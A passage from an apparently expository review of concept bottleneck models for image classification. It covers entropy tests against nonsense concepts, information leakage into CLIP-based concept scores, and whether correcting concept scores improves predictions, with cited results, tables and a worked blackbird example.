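| Relevant | 3.660 | 4.305 | 3.077 | 4.479 | 4.456 | 4.482 |
| Roman law | 4.504 | 4.491 | 4.505 | 4.480 | 4.422 | 4.472 |
| Random strings | 4.565 | 4.553 | 4.566 | 4.555 | 4.542 | 4.557 |

SAIL separates relevant concepts from nonsense well on ImageNet100 and Places365. On CUB the gap is much smaller, with 74 equally strong concepts for the bird attributes and 89 for Roman law. This may be because many bird attributes apply to any given bird, so few stand out.

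The measure hardly works with CLIP. Relevant concepts and Roman law tie on ImageNet100, and Roman law has the lower entropy on the other two datasets. Tapli and colleagues also tested FLAIR and SigLIP. They describe the separation as clear throughout, but in their own results Roman law scores better than the relevant concepts in four of the twelve combinations of model and dataset.

Low entropy also does not identify the best vision-language model for a bottleneck. On ImageNet100, SAIL gives by far the lowest entropy for the relevant concepts, but with ResNet features it produced the least accurate bottleneck of the four models, at 85.56% compared with 89.16% for CLIP and 90.12% for SigLIP. Tapli and colleagues warn against using one threshold for all models.

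The length of the list also affects the result, even though the measure always uses 100 scores. CUB's attribute list has 370 entries, so its top 100 include many ordinary scores and are more spread out than the top 100 of 2,500 random strings. For independent scores drawn from a standard normal distribution, the expected entropy is about 4.42 with 370 concepts and 4.51 with 2,500. This difference of 0.09 is as large as the gap between bird attributes and random strings with CLIP, and more than a third of the gap with SAIL. On ImageNet100, the relevant list is the longer one, at 4,751 concepts, so length cannot explain its large lead with SAIL.

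Tapli and colleagues also used entropy to clean up a list made of 75% bird attributes and 25% random words. They repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. Random words made up 17.9% of the concepts removed this way, compared with 13.7% of those removed at random. But random removal should pick random words about 25% of the time, their share of the list. Unless the percentages measure something else, the entropy-guided method removed fewer random words than expected by chance.

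## Whether the named concepts carry the explanation

If a classifier labels a photograph "red-headed woodpecker" and lists "a red head" as the largest contribution, most people will take the red head to be the reason. The nonsense experiments suggest a sceptical argument against this reading:

1. To explain a prediction by named concepts is to claim that the classifier picked the class because of what the names mean.
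2. Names with no relevant meaning give about the same accuracy.
3. So high accuracy is no evidence that the meanings did any work.
4. So the explanation is unsupported.

The step about accuracy is sound. But the argument does not show that the names do no work, which is a stronger claim.

### What follows from equal accuracy

Taken literally, the claim about meaning is false of every trained bottleneck. After training, the classifier computes only with numbers, so renaming "a red head" to "gsankm" would not change any prediction, even if people had carefully labelled the concepts by hand. The number next to the name may still measure whether the bird has a red head, and it may have affected the decision.

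Equal accuracy is also not universal. Nonsense matches real concepts in a linear bottleneck with hundreds of them, but not in one with four. Where it does match, Bayes' rule shows why accuracy is no evidence. Let $M$ be the hypothesis that the scores measure what their names describe, and let $A$ be the observed accuracy. Then

$$\frac{P(M\mid A)}{P(\text{not }M\mid A)}=\frac{P(A\mid M)}{P(A\mid \text{not }M)}\cdot\frac{P(M)}{P(\text{not }M)}.$$

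If meaningless scores reach this accuracy as often as meaningful ones, the first factor on the right is 1, and the accuracy neither raises nor lowers the odds. The explanation is therefore unsupported only if nothing else supports it.

Equally accurate models can also work in different ways. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) calls this the Rashomon effect and describes how many models with similar error differ in simplicity, fairness and the importance they give to each variable. *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) presents a way to train similarly accurate bottleneck models that solve the same task through different concepts.

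### Two bottlenecks and one blackbird

Suppose a classifier has to tell a red-winged blackbird from a Brewer's blackbird, which has no red on its wings. The classifier uses two image features, the redness of the wings $r$ and the length of the beak $l$. For one photograph of a red-winged blackbird, $r=0.8$ and $l=0.3$ (all the numbers are invented). A positive total means "red-winged blackbird".

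One bottleneck has the concepts "red wings", with the score $r$, and "long beak", with the score $l$. Their weights are 2 and −1, so the total is

$$2\times0.8-1\times0.3=1.3.$$

The other has the concepts "gsankm", with the score $r+l$, and "qkfns", with the score $r-l$. Their weights are 0.5 and 1.5, and the total is

$$0.5\times1.1+1.5\times0.5=1.3.$$

Both formulas simplify to $2r-l$, so the two bottlenecks agree on every possible photograph and have the same accuracy on any dataset. They still differ in what a person can learn from them, which depends on three questions:

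- Does the score detect the concept?
- Does the decision depend on that score?
- Would a person who corrects the score change the decision in the expected way?

In both bottlenecks the decision depends on the scores, but only the "red wings" score detects what its name describes, because "gsankm" has no meaning. Suppose a shadow hides the colour, so that $r$ comes out as 0.1. Both totals fall to −0.1, and both predictions are wrong. A person who sees the red wings can set that score back to 0.8, which restores the total of 1.3. Nobody could correct the "gsankm" score, because nobody knows what it should be.

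So "red wings" can be a correct explanation even though the classifier would have worked just as well with a random direction. Finding out whether real bottlenecks resemble this one requires testing them.

### Whether the scores detect what they name

Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Concept Localization in CLIP-based Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether CLIP's score for a concept rises when the concept is visible. They chose a part that belongs to one class but not another, such as a dome in photographs of monuments. They compared CLIP's average score for the part across three groups of images: those of the first class that show the part, those of the first class that don't, and those of the other class. The failure rate is how often a group without the part had a higher average than the group with it.

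| Dataset | Part visible | Same class, part not visible | Other class | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MonumAI (monuments) | 18.16 | 18.09 | 16.71 | 40% |
| CUB | 15.58 | 15.61 | 12.73 | 50% |
| ImageNet | 19.35 | 19.18 | 14.82 | 40% |

On CUB, the score was no better than a coin toss at indicating whether the part was visible, but it was much lower for the other class. CLIP's score for a part seems to measure mostly whether the image shows the kind of thing that has that part. Such a score is very useful for classification, so accuracy does not reveal the problem.

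The test is hard, though. The failure rates compare groups, so they do not give CLIP's error rate on single images. When a bird's tail is missing from a photograph, it is usually because something hides it or the frame cuts it off. CLIP may fail to detect that the tail is missing and still tell red wings from brown ones.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared several bottlenecks with human concept labels. They gave every model the concepts that people had used to annotate the dataset, so poor names could not explain wrong labels. In one dataset, Shapes3d, the task is to say whether a computer-generated scene contains a red pill. About a third of CLIP's positive concept labels were right (precision 0.32), and it found about a third of the concepts present (recall 0.30). Yet the Label-free model built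 on CLIP scored 0.96 out of 1 on the task, compared with 0.99 for a bottleneck trained on the true concept labels.

On CUB, the two were also nearly equal at naming the species, at 0.68 and 0.69, but their scores matched the human labels to very different degrees, at 0.25 and 0.91. This match is measured by the area under the ROC curve, where guessing normally gives 0.5, so the 0.25 is odd and only the size of the gap is safe to use. Debole and colleagues conclude that task accuracy and concept quality are not strongly correlated.

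In classification by description, it is harder to check whether CLIP detects a described feature, because each score is for a class name and a descriptor together. A changed prediction does not show that CLIP found the feature.

### Irrelevant digits and information leakage

A score can detect its concept and still carry other information. Researchers studied this leakage before anyone built bottlenecks from CLIP. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested whether a classifier could tell odd from even digits in images of handwriting. The bottleneck had just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was "no" for every image. Half the digits were odd, so a classifier that used only the concepts should have been right 50% of the time, but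 this one was right 69% of the time.

The concept network was not trained on the odd-or-even labels, so it could not have learned to encode them. The leak came from its probabilities, because an image that looks a little like a 4 gets a slightly higher probability than one that looks nothing like it, and this resemblance differs between a 9 and a 0, for example. The two probabilities followed the direction in which the images varied most, and that direction alone was enough to tell odd from even with 86% accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues also tried concepts defined by random planes through the space of images, and these leaked more information as more of them were used. The success of random words in CLIP bottlenecks is a later case of the same effect.

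Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the digit experiment and also rounded each probability to a yes or no. Accuracy was 67.3% with the probabilities and 50.5% with the rounded answers. Rounding removed the leak in this experiment because every answer became "no", but rounding does not always prevent leaks. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can carry a lot of information about the images, at least for data as simple as handwritten digits.

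Relevant concepts can also leak information. In another of their experiments, the correct label depended on three independent facts, but the bottleneck had concepts for only two of them. A classifier given the true values of those two concepts scored 0.875, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The bottleneck, with its concept and class layers trained together, scored 0.999. Its two concept scores had picked up information about the missing fact, and the classifier no longer gave the concepts their true importance.

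### Debole and colleagues' leakage score

Debole and colleagues turned this idea into a measure, based on the principle that concepts with little relation to the class should be poor at predicting it. They compute it in three steps:

1. Sort the $k$ concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, with the weakest first.
2. For each $\ell$ from 1 to $k$, train one linear classifier on the true values of the first $\ell$ concepts and another on the bottleneck's scores for the same concepts. Call their results $F^{\text{true}}_\ell$ and $F^{\text{score}}_\ell$, where 1 is perfect.
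3. Average the amounts by which the scores do better than the true values, and rescale the result so that its maximum is 1.

$$\mathrm{LEAK}=\frac{1}{kZ}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\max\big(F^{\text{score}}_\ell-F^{\text{true}}_\ell,\,0\big),\qquad Z=1-\frac1k\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}F^{\text{true}}_\ell.$$

For example, suppose there are three concepts, the true values give 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the scores give 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The gaps are 0.4, 0.2 and 0, which average 0.2. The true values average 0.5, so $Z$ is 0.5 and the leakage is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

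The table gives the measured values. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and the task is to predict their recorded gender from 39 other attributes.

| Bottleneck | Shapes3d | CelebA | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on human or true concept labels | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| LaBo | 0.81 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Label-free | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.02 |

Leakage depends on the dataset as much as on the method. VLG-CBM leaks least on Shapes3d and most on CelebA, and even the bottleneck trained on correct labels leaks on all three datasets.

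A model can have low leakage even if its concepts are poor. On Shapes3d, VLG-CBM scored only 0.52 on the task, so it had little information about the class to leak. On CUB, the Label-free model's concept scores matched the human labels poorly, yet its leakage is close to zero. The measure counts only the information about the class that the scores add beyond the true values, and the 112 true attributes probably identify a bird well enough to leave little to add. The measure also cannot be computed for "gsankm", which has no true value.

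### Whether the decision depends on the listed scores

Every score with a non-zero weight contributes to the decision, but an explanation normally lists only the largest few. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class, about half of the Label-free model's predictions changed, as did most of LaBo's and 98% of those from Yan and colleagues' bottleneck, in which every concept has a weight for every class.

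The test is somewhat harsher than reading an explanation in practice, because it uses the same five largest weights for every image, while an explanation lists the largest contributions to one decision.

Another test is to remove the relevant concepts. *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that setting the scores of class-related concepts to zero lowers accuracy by about 20% on average. This is good evidence that the decisions depend on those scores, but little evidence that they depend on what the concepts mean, since deleting "gsankm" from the blackbird example would also lower the total, from 1.3 to 0.75.

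A concept's score can affect the classifier's decision even when the concept is absent from the image. In an example from *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, the classifier wrongly labelled an image "barbershop" because of a high score for "a sign that says barbershop", though the image contained no such sign. Removing the connection between this concept and the class corrected the prediction, so the explanation had correctly identified why the classifier made the error.

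### Whether corrections have the expected effect

Correcting a concept's score tests both whether the score detects the concept and whether the model's output depends on it. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, call performance under such interventions "the only robust indicator of interpretability" in a concept bottleneck. Their example is a model that recommends cancer treatments from biopsy images, using concepts such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, and training can encode information about this in the score for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then also changes that information, and the new recommendation may have nothing to do with the correction.

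Pang Wei Koh and colleagues found in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) that a model's accuracy does not predict how well correcting its concepts works. Giving the models correct concept values improved most of them, but slightly increased the errors of one trained to favour class accuracy over concept accuracy.

The results are worse for label-free bottlenecks. *Measuring What Matters* compares them with bottlenecks trained on human concept labels, using 25 CUB species and Derm7pt, a set of skin images in which doctors labelled seven diagnostic signs. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

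| Dataset | Source of the concept labels | Before correction | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, 25 species | People | 39.6 | 70.6 |
| CUB, 25 species | CLIP (label-free) | 84.8 | 44.5 |
| Derm7pt | Doctors | 69.0 | 83.8 |
| Derm7pt | CLIP (label-free) | 69.7 | 68.8 |

On CUB, the label-free model starts more than twice as accurate but loses almost half of its accuracy when people supply the right answers. It loses only 1.5 points when they make no more than ten corrections per image. The CUB figures come from a single training run. On Derm7pt, correcting up to two signs lowers accuracy to 60.0%, but accuracy recovers when all seven are right.

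A variation on the blackbird example shows how a correct answer can do harm. Suppose a third bottleneck has the concept "red wings" with the score $r+l$, so that beak length has leaked into it, and "long beak" with the score $l$. With weights of 2 and −3, its total is again $2r-l$. A red-winged blackbird with an unusually long beak has $r=0.8$ and $l=1.2$, which gives

$$2\times2.0-3\times1.2=0.4,$$

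and the prediction is correct. Now a person confirms that the wings are red, and the software replaces the score with the usual value for red-winged birds, 1.1. The total becomes $2.2-3.6=-1.4$, and the prediction is wrong. The person changed nothing about the concept, but the replacement erased the information about the beak that the other weight relied on.

*Measuring What Matters* tests whether the named concepts carry the explanation, using drawings of fictional robots that belong to one of two types. The researchers replaced each selected score in the label-free model with a standard value for "present" or "absent", matching the model's own answer. This left every answer unchanged, but accuracy on the affected robots fell by 5 to 11 points, depending on the concept list. Supplying the true answers lowered accuracy by 5 to 15 points. The researchers conclude that the model relied on leaked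 information in the exact scores.

Replacing the scores with standard values may itself have caused part of the loss. These values were close to the lowest and highest scores in the training data and, as in Park's test of corrections, discarded legitimate detail. The bottleneck with human labels had an advantage because its final layer was trained on yes-or-no values, the same kind of input that a correction supplies. These results show that people cannot rely on correcting label-free scores, but they are weaker evidence that the scores fail to track the concepts at all.

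### Corrections that give away the class

Other studies report large gains from interventions. In *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, the connections between concepts and classes come from text instead of a separate final layer. Raising the scores of concepts labelled as present increased accuracy from 81.74% to 87.06% on ImageNet and from 76.46% to 83.16% on CUB. With shuffled concept labels, the same procedure gave 81.08% and 53.54%, so the gain depended on raising the right scores.

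However, the labels may reveal the image's class. An object detector produced them, and for the training images it searched only for concepts on the list for the image's true class. If the test labels were produced the same way, every concept the researchers raised was a hint about the class. Shuffling removes both the hints and the concepts' meanings, so it doesn't show which caused the gain.

The problem is plainer in *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), where the bottleneck is a written caption of the image. Adding one concept to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 points on the classes the model confused most often. But that concept came from the top of the true class's list, whether or not the image showed it.

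Nonsense descriptors could pass this kind of test. If "bird pizza" counts as present in every painted bunting and in no other bird, correcting its score reveals the species. A convincing test needs someone to judge each image without knowing its class. The CUB experiment in *Measuring What Matters* comes closer because it uses labels for individual photographs instead of one set of attributes per species.

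Supplying wrong concept values on purpose is also a useful test. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) points out that a model bypassing its concepts should respond less to both corrections and errors. In its experiments, bottlenecks whose internal features matched their concepts better gained more from correct values and lost more from incorrect ones.

### Replies from defenders of concept bottlenecks

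One response is to use fewer concepts. Yan and colleagues' method learns a small number of vectors from labelled images and then, according to Srivastava and colleagues, matches each vector to the nearest phrase from a language model. With only eight concepts, a person can read every score, including the small contributions that a longer list would hide. Random phrases also do much worse at this size. But the method uses the labelled images to select phrases that separate the classes well, and those phrases may not be true of the images. Srivastava and colleagues show that some of the method's decisions rest on concepts absent from the image, and they suspect that such a short list cannot describe varied pictures.

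VLG-CBM tries to make the concept names matter by using a detector to ground the annotations in the images. How much this helps depends on the detector. Debole and colleagues compared Grounding DINO's annotations with human labels. On CUB, its precision was 0.97 and its recall 0.90, although Srivastava and colleagues' own check found that only 72% of its positive annotations were correct. On CelebA, both precision and recall were about 0.55, and on Shapes3d, precision was 0.18. Grounding also fails to make the names matter if the detector searches only the images of selected classes, as the results with random bird names showed.

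Training on human labels does not guarantee that the named concepts explain a model's predictions either. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) tested five kinds of bottleneck trained on such labels and found that a model can be accurate on both classes and concepts and still have leakage and scores that depend on the wrong part of the image. They conclude that no single measure is sufficient, which conflicts with Parisini and colleagues' reliance on interventions.

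Treating the names as summaries avoids the sceptical argument most completely. Some bottlenecks, such as M-CBM, use a sparse autoencoder to find patterns in the image features and name them only afterwards. Debole and colleagues describe another, DN-CBM, which uses CLIP to choose the names. The names play no part in training, so equal accuracy under other names is no objection. Each name is a guess about what makes a score rise, and anyone can test it by checking whether it predicts the score on new images.

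Alshami and colleagues found that bottlenecks built on sparse autoencoders tend to have more consistent concepts than other bottlenecks trained without concept labels. Some of the patterns an autoencoder finds may still have no short name that fits. Nobody can specify the concepts in advance either, so a hospital that wanted a classifier to use its doctors' own diagnostic signs couldn't be sure that the autoencoder would find them.
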